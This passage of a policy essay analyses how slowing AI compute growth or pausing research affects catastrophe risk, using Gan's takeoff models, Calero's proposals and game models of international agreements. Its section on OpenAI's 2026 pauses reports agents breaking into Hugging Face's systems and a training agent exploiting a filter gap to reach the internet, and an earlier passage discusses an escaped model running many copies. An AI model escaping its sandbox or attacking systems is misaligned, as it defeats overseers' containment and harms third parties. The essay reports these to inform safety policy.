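A year without capability research delays the end of takeoff by only 5.2 months, because the company resumes that research with four times as many chips. It then moves through the most dangerous levels faster than it would have without the halt. A year without new chips causes a longer delay, even though research never stops, and the company spends more time at the most dangerous levels because it has fewer chips by then. But most of that benefit disappears if the chip stock can jump back to the level it would otherwise have reached.

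Whether compute can jump back after a slowdown depends on the chip industry. Suppose a company with 100 units of compute would have had 2,700 after three years, but a ban on building data centres stops all additions for the first two. If chip factories stop expanding during the ban, the company may add only 200 units in the third year and end with 300. If the factories keep growing by selling to other buyers, it might add 1,800 and reach 1,900. If manufacturers have also stored the 800 units it would have bought during the ban, it reaches the full 2,700. A ban on data centres therefore leaves a large overhang if chips pile up in warehouses or elsewhere in the world, while a slowdown caused by a shortage of chip factories leaves very little because the chips were never made.

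A reader of Stein-Perlman's post pointed to another danger of capping training while chips accumulate. If a dangerous model escaped onto other computers, a larger stock of chips would let many more copies of it run. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and the reader guessed that GPT-4 needed about 10,000 to train but could run on about eight. Slower growth in the stock of chips would reduce this danger as well.

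An overhang can also reduce risk in Gan's model. If safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month halt on capability research at the start of takeoff still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points, because the company waits with a fairly harmless model and later spends less time with dangerous ones. A halt that starts after about month 13 raises the risk, because the model is already dangerous by then. Gan notes that this result requires the total danger of moving to stronger models to be the same at any speed. If rapid jumps are more dangerous than gradual progress, catching up after the halt could make things worse.

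### Whether late time is worth more

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that faster AI progress now tends to cause slower progress later. He thought it plausible that making AI as impressive today as it would otherwise be in a year would bring advanced AI forward by only half a year, because investment, hardware and the training of new researchers would still take time. Society would lose a year of preparation now and get half a year back later. If later years were twice as useful for safety as the year lost, the loss and the gain would cancel out.

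The same arithmetic applies in reverse to a slowdown, which might add a year of time now but remove half a year of it later. Christiano thought most safety work at the time was less than a tenth as valuable as work done close to a catastrophe. He still judged that faster progress had probably done more harm than good since about GPT-3, but he argued that the harm was smaller than it looked.

The argument is weaker against slower compute growth than against delaying one particular discovery. Christiano expected later progress to make up for the delay partly because hardware and investment would keep growing in the meantime. If their growth slows, later progress makes up for less of the delay.

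The people Christiano was answering agreed that progress had become harmful, but they thought he treated the path of AI as inevitable. They argued that without GPT-2 and GPT-3 to draw attention to scaling, the field might have developed a different and safer kind of AI. A researcher at AI Impacts also reported that in data on AI and other technologies, large advances did not seem to slow later progress. This counts against Christiano's view, but the researcher called the work very preliminary and had done no rigorous statistics.

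Tom Davidson also tentatively prefers an international pause in two years to an immediate one, though he supports efforts to make a pause possible. In the same discussion, another participant warned that AI may be bad at philosophy and long-term strategy. If so, a later pause would come when AI could speed up coding, science and the manipulation of people much more than the work people most needed the pause for.

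If safety research depends on a long series of insights, as Yudkowsky thought, having stronger models later may not make up for lost years of research. A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence proposes to slow down AI development immediately and "then later slow down even more".

Gan's model gives a more exact answer for the takeoff period. An early pause adds little danger because weak AI models are fairly safe to study. As the AI improves, waiting becomes more dangerous and less danger remains for new knowledge to prevent. If the capability team's chips go to safety research during the pause, even a short pause that starts after month 16.7 of 18 raises the risk.

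Pausing later looks better if we instead assume that safety researchers learn more from stronger models, or that lessons from weak models stop applying to stronger ones. The table shows how much a 12-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75%. After the pause, the company follows its original path a year late.

| Productivity of safety research during takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best time to start | Reduction if the pause starts at once | Reduction at the best time |
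|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | All | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting is clearly better only if both changes apply, and even then pausing immediately is only three points worse. That loss is worth accepting to avoid the risk of starting too late.

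These results don't refute Christiano, because Gan counts months from the arrival of the Automated Coder, a far stronger system than anything researchers had in 2023. The months Gan calls early are therefore late by Christiano's standard. The two views are consistent if the best time to slow down is when AI has become useful for safety research but is not yet very dangerous.

### Calero's case for tightening restrictions

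Felipe Calero's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) proposes a policy based on that idea. Calero is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable, but wants governments to know how to carry one out. He argues that preparation does the most good in a "critical window", the range of capability just before AI becomes dangerous. A six-month pause well before the window only delays it. If developers catch up after the pause, they may pass through the window faster than they would have without the pause, as happens after the research halt in Gan's model.

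Calero would therefore start slowing AI before the window and continue until researchers had prepared enough. Nobody can know exactly where the window begins, so he wants limits that officials can adjust. For example, they might let a cap on training compute rise slowly and restrict its growth most where extra time is most useful. He prefers this to one long pause because researchers may run out of useful things to learn from models at a fixed level. He warns that spending longer in the window also carries risk, since thieves have more time to steal a powerful model.

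Calero's main proposal combines a hard cap on how much compute a company could use for research, a progressive tax below the cap, and a separate limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. He thinks caps suit dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, while taxes suit harms that grow gradually. To slow job losses, he would also tax the use of the most capable models.

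Overhang makes any such policy harder to enforce the longer the policy lasts. Better chips and methods make it cheaper to exceed the limit, so more companies and countries could do it, and each would gain more by cheating. Letting capability rise slowly partly reduces this problem. Calero suggests that governments could also keep the restrictions until AI progress slows naturally, for instance because training runs reach physical limits. The overhang would then disappear without a sudden jump in capability.

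Like the Institute for Progress, Calero opposes data centre moratoriums because they also affect customers. A moratorium would restrict scientific tools such as the protein-structure system AlphaFold and deprive institutions of practice with less capable AI. These are real drawbacks, but a moratorium may leave less overhang than Calero's own cap on research compute. If a company's research compute stayed constant for two years while its total compute tripled each year, it could increase research compute ninefold just by returning to its old share. At an elasticity of 0.5, capability research would immediately become three times as fast. Calero's cap is therefore safest if officials can keep it in place until it is no longer needed.

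### A steady slowdown or a pause

In 2026, users of the forum LessWrong debated whether a steady slowdown would be better than a pause. One writer wanted to slow AI so that as much progress as it made in 2025 would take five to ten years. Governments would start the slowdown as soon as they could and keep it in place until developers built superintelligence, so nobody would have to decide when to end it.

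A critic replied that these arguments work just as well for a pause. In the critic's view, choosing the right speed is as hard as choosing the right moment to stop, and people know no more about when scaling is safe than about when ending a pause would be safe. The critic added that a pause is simpler for governments to define and enforce. Another reader objected that, at a steady pace, the most complex AI might always be ahead of the most complex AI that people understand. This reader would halt progress at each level until scientists broadly agreed that they understood the strongest current systems.

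Halting at each level gives researchers a fixed target, but it requires agreement on what counts as understanding. An overhang also builds up during each halt if chips keep accumulating. A steady slowdown gives researchers new models to study and reduces the overhang somewhat, but a government could easily set the pace too fast.

Slower compute growth can produce only a moderate version of the steady slowdown. In the AI Futures Model, even stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 would cut progress only to roughly a quarter of its speed. To make one year's progress take five to ten years, governments would also have to limit research directly.

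### Learning first, then following the original path

If companies can wait without rushing afterwards, compute growth becomes useful for safety. Gan shows this with a policy he calls "learn-then-replay". Suppose a company starts takeoff with 100 units of compute and would normally use 50 for capability research.

1. For a year, the company uses all its compute for safety research. Capability stays where it is.
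2. Compute grows fourfold in that year, so the company now has 400 units.
3. It resumes capability research with 50 units, the number it would have used a year earlier. That is one eighth of its compute instead of half.
4. The other 350 units go to safety research. The proportions stay the same as the stock grows, and each level of capability arrives exactly a year late.

In general, a company that waits τ months can follow its original path with this share of its compute:

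x₀ × e^(−Gτ)

Here x₀ is capability research's usual share and G is the growth rate of compute. If that share is one half and compute grows fourfold a year, waiting a year gives 0.5 ÷ 4 = 0.125.

According to Gan, this policy could keep the danger below about 5% a month without delaying any level of capability by more than a year if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in his main scenario. At that level, each month of research at the usual share of compute removes 5.8% of the danger still ahead, compared with 8.3% in the main scenario. If safety research is less than 57% as productive, no policy could meet both conditions.

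At the 69% level, learn-then-replay leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75% at full speed in his main scenario, but that scenario assumes more productive safety research. With the less productive research, his equations give about 88% at full speed, a figure he didn't publish. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, learn-then-replay lowers the probability from 75% to 2%.

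This reduction requires withholding AI services from customers until takeoff ends after 30 months. They lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two. A version with smaller losses is available if regulators can be sure that safety research is as productive as in the main scenario. In that version, the company learns for 7.5 months and afterwards gives 21% of its compute to capability research, 40% to safety and 39% to customers. The five-year loss falls to 4.1%, but the probability of catastrophe rises from 2% to 8%.

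Gan assumes that compute grows regardless of the policy, but his model doesn't cover who would pay for the chips. A company without customers for two and a half years would struggle to quadruple its compute every year, so investors or a government would have to finance it. He also assumes that lessons from the first year still apply to much stronger AI models. If half of that knowledge is lost during takeoff, the policy needs safety research to be more productive than in his main scenario.

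Learn-then-replay would fail if compute stopped growing. On the original path, the company's capability research needs 50 units of compute at the start of takeoff and 400 at the end. If the company's compute stopped growing at 400 units after the year of waiting, capability research would need all of it by the end of takeoff, leaving nothing for safety. If it never grew beyond 100, the company couldn't follow the path to the end.

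Yet the same growth works against safety if nobody holds the company to the smaller share. After the year of waiting, it could put half of its 400 units back into capability research, giving that work 200 units instead of 50. It would then progress twice as fast and finish takeoff nearly seven months earlier than under the replay. For a milder policy, in which customers keep their usual share during a 12-month pause, Gan finds a 15% probability of catastrophe if the company follows its original path afterwards and 20% if it returns to its usual share. The comparison is inexact because the two pauses start six weeks apart. Both results are much better than full speed, so in this model the year of safety research matters more than whether the company catches up afterwards.

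### OpenAI's two pauses in 2026

OpenAI twice stopped some of its work in 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives two reasons for the company's slowdown that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "critical" level for cyberattacks under the company's safety rules.

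Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when OpenAI published the statement, though smaller runs continued so that researchers could test the models and safeguards.

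Engineers used the pause to isolate risky work from the internet and expand monitoring, which OpenAI estimated added about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covered. Many Astra projects had to wait for more secure systems, and the company moved safety and alignment work to those systems first. The pause therefore temporarily favoured safety research over capability research, which a general shortage of chips wouldn't do by itself.

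The pause had no obvious lasting effect on capability. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI soon released GPT-6 Astra and then revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

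The new safeguards failed within weeks. On 20 September, an agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web with no live connection. It found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. Kahn (*OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026) noted that the upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

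OpenAI resumed work on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). This pause was broader than the one in the summer and probably held up safety researchers too, because they need to evaluate the strongest models.

Several changes outlasted the pause. While it was in effect, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. In October, the company said frontier models would no longer have internet access during training (Campbell, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026). OpenAI can also now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

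Neither pause lasted long enough to show which of Stein-Perlman's models is closer to the truth. A company that quadruples its compute every year adds only about 4% in 11 days, so hardly any overhang could build up. The pauses show that a developer can use a short stop to fix a known weakness, and that the next weakness may appear soon after. In Calero's terms, the extra days mattered less than the permanent restrictions that followed, since those will still apply when OpenAI trains more dangerous models.

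OpenAI also says that pausing put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It now wants all leading developers to agree on capability thresholds that none may cross without adequate safeguards.

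## Rivals who do not slow down

OpenAI's complaint about its competitive disadvantage applies to any slowdown that restricts only some developers. Shah feared that less careful companies would overtake careful ones, while opponents of American restraint mostly fear that China would overtake the United States.

### Companies in one country

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies his takeoff model to three identical companies. A company that finishes takeoff earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any one company ruins all three. A company that speeds up alone gets the whole advantage over its rivals but adds only a third as much danger as if all three had sped up.

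The companies therefore race, putting half of their compute into capability research. If they had to agree on one research share, the share that maximized their joint profits would be 0.06%. Takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. The prize explains most of this difference, but Gan chose its strength so that racing companies would devote half of their compute to research. His result shows how strong the incentive must be to produce such a race, but it doesn't measure the incentive's actual strength.

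If only one company cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability falls to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of the one the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula, the careful company's chance of winning the prize would fall from about 33% to about 1%, so few managers would volunteer.

The White House Accord doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it leaves this incentive in place. Even if auditors made every company spend 25% of its compute on safety, the companies in Gan's model would respond by raising capability research to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would be 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also limited capability research.

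A government can impose a common rule on companies in its own country. But if those companies kept 0.06% of their compute in capability research, the foreign rival in Gan's other model would overtake them after about 14 months. They would need to keep about 0.85% there to stay ahead.

### How far behind China is

The United States hosted about 75% of the computing power of the world's known AI supercomputers in 2025. China came second, with at most a third as much. These figures are based on location, so China's share excludes the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. New American rules restrict that access, and The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that the rules have helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

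Chinese models are closer to the frontier than China's share of compute might suggest. According to Epoch AI, they have trailed American models by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about 8 months behind the frontier. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, reported a performance gap of only about 3%, but a small difference in scores can still take months to close when models improve quickly.

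The gap also changes fast. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Moonshot normally releases a major model every six months. It expects to need at least 12 months per model if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That is one company's forecast, but it suggests slower compute growth would hold back followers as well as leaders.

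### Whether followers would slow down too

The AI Futures Project argues that China would progress more slowly if American companies slowed down, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from. One way to learn from a model is distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output to train Chinese ones (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, AsiaOne, 2026). Anthropic also says that unauthorized distillation is helping Chinese rivals catch up, though it has a commercial interest in stopping the practice (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

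The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted. It also argues that racing may not preserve the lead, because American companies can't yet protect their models from foreign governments and China could steal a superhuman AI soon after an American company built one. If companies improved their security while they slowed down, they might end up further ahead.

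Gan turns these estimates into an equation for a follower:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term covers everything the follower learns from the leader, and δ is the fraction of the gap that this learning closes each month. Gan sets it at 10.6%. As the follower approaches a halted leader, it has less left to copy and must rely on its own slower research. If u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops, and research speed is otherwise constant:

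catch-up time ÷ original lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

When copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress, u is 3.9 and the ratio is 2, so a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. But nobody has measured the 80%. Gan got it by working backwards from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so it can't confirm them. With the same 12-month catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply that copying supplies 94% of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

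The follower in Gan's model also does very little research of its own, about as much as the leader could do with 1.7% of its own compute. This seems low for China. By Gan's equations, a follower with a quarter of the leader's compute would catch up in eight months even without copying, and sooner if it copied. The 12-month figure is therefore probably optimistic.

### When a rule that helps at home raises the risk worldwide

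In Gan's scenario, both countries can cause a global catastrophe, and the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. The table shows what happens when the leader adopts one of the rules discussed earlier while the follower keeps racing.

| Leader's policy | Global probability of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Part of it from the follower | Global probability if the follower's danger continues until it finishes |
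|---|---|---|---|
| Full-speed race | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |
| Minimum shares, 5% for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 25% for safety, all of the increase from customers | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| Delay before using new models for research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| Monthly risk limit | 97% | 47 points | 99% |

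The 12-month pause is the longest that keeps the leader ahead. It works well in the first column because the leader waits while both countries' models are weak, then passes quickly through the dangerous levels before the follower gets far into them.

A monthly risk limit, the AI Futures Project's preferred domestic rule, slows the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when models are most dangerous. Without a follower, the limit would lower the leader's own risk from 75% to 65%. With a follower, the leader's long wait gives a less careful country time to build models that are almost as capable, and both countries then run dangerous models at once. This makes the limit the worst rule in the table.

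All the figures in the first column assume that danger ends everywhere once one country completes takeoff, perhaps because its AI can protect the whole world. Gan offers no evidence for this assumption, and almost all of the benefit of a pause depends on it. If the follower remains dangerous until it finishes its own takeoff, a pause lowers the probability only from 99% to 94%. In that case, minimum shares do better than a pause, because a slower leader gives the follower less to copy and more time to learn about safety.

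The follower's safety knowledge also matters a great deal when the follower continues to pose a danger. If it learned about safety as fast as the leader, the probability with the pause would be 62% instead of 94%. If it kept learning at its slower rate but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the probability would be 47%. Companies that want their restraint to help abroad therefore have a strong reason to share safety research, even with rivals they don't trust.

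### Slower compute growth in one country or both

Gan's equations can be used to model slower growth in the leader's compute against a racing follower, though he doesn't test this case. The approximate figures below, which he did not publish, assume that growth stops at the start of takeoff, that the first country to finish ends the danger, and that safety research needs no additional compute.

| | Follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate | Follower learns at the same rate |
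|---|---|---|
| Compute grows in both countries | 80% | 78% |
| Only the leader's compute stops growing | 86% | 73% |
| Compute stops growing in both countries | 80% | 70% |

A freeze that lowers the leader's own risk raises the global risk if the follower is careless. The leader still finishes first, but much later, and by then the follower has covered about 70% of the capability range, compared with 35% in the full-speed race. If the follower is as careful as the leader, the same freeze lowers the global risk.

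Extending the freeze to both countries helps in either case, but with a careless follower it only returns the risk to its original level. The results would be worse if safety research needed compute as much as capability research does. A national ban on new data centres is therefore hard to justify by its direct effect on safety if foreign developers are much less careful. Its supporters would have to show that it makes an international agreement more likely.

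Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, argued on a Lawfare podcast that a deal with China is more likely once the United States has good rules for its own AI companies. China hawks say the United States can't restrict its companies until China does the same. Kokotajlo's view is a political judgment, and no country has yet tested it with limits on frontier AI.

### Why agreements weaken as compute grows

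If both countries pause and continue safety research, neither falls behind. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause lowers the global probability of catastrophe to 27%, only slightly lower than if the leader pauses alone. But a joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the probability is 7%, although it is 79% if the follower continues to pose a danger until it finishes.

Each country would still be tempted to resume research in secret. Inspectors need to discover this before the cheater catches up, and they have less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. Both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme that starts later has more compute from its first day. If the follower starts cheating when the pause begins, it needs 12 months to reach the frozen leader. If it starts a year into the pause it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7, even though the visible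 gap in capability stays the same throughout.

Gan uses a simple game to work out when an agreement would fail. Each government values cooperation at 2.5, an open race at 1.0 and successful cheating at 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating doesn't pay if the chance of getting caught in time is at least 32%:

(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.32

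When there is less time to catch a cheater, inspectors have to find evidence faster to keep the chance at 32%, which costs more. Neither government will spend more on inspections than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing. With Gan's inspection costs, spending reaches this limit in month 18.9 of a three-year pause, when a cheater needs 6.9 months to catch up. Cooperation can last until month 31.8 if inspections cost half as much, but it can't begin if they cost twice as much.

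An agreement lasts longer if it also requires the follower to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify that it does. Cooperation then becomes safer and more valuable to both governments, so they will pay for more inspections, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5. An agreement is harder to sustain when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind in capability could catch up in 4.4 months, which is too little time for an agreement even to start at Gan's usual inspection cost.

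These dates depend on values that Gan made up to illustrate the game. When he uses the much higher risks of his own takeoff scenario, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart, so its threat to restart wouldn't deter cheating.

### How slower compute growth would extend an agreement

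Slower compute growth would give inspectors more time. If a follower starts cheating *d* months into the pause, its own research after another *v* months is proportional to:

e^(γ(d + v))

Here γ is the growth rate of its research capacity, which in Gan's model is half the growth rate of its compute. The term d makes late cheating faster than early cheating, but less so when γ is smaller. If γ is zero, the date of cheating makes no difference.

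The table compares three growth rates from the start of the pause. Gan published the figures for six-month doubling and the first figure for 12-month doubling, and the others come from applying his equations.

| Compute doubles every | Catch-up time at the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | When it falls below 6.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.0 months | 8.6 months | 5.7 months | Month 18.9 |
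| 12 months | 13.3 months | 11.3 months | 9.4 months | About month 42 |
| Never | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | 15.1 months | Never |

With compute doubling every 12 months, the agreement would last the whole three-year pause. In Gan's own test of faster growth, with compute doubling every three months, cooperation ends in month 10.9.

Slower growth would also leave a smaller compute overhang if the agreement collapsed. But a limit on chips has to cover the country that might cheat. If only American compute grew more slowly, a Chinese programme would catch up just as quickly as before, and American companies would have fewer chips to respond with.
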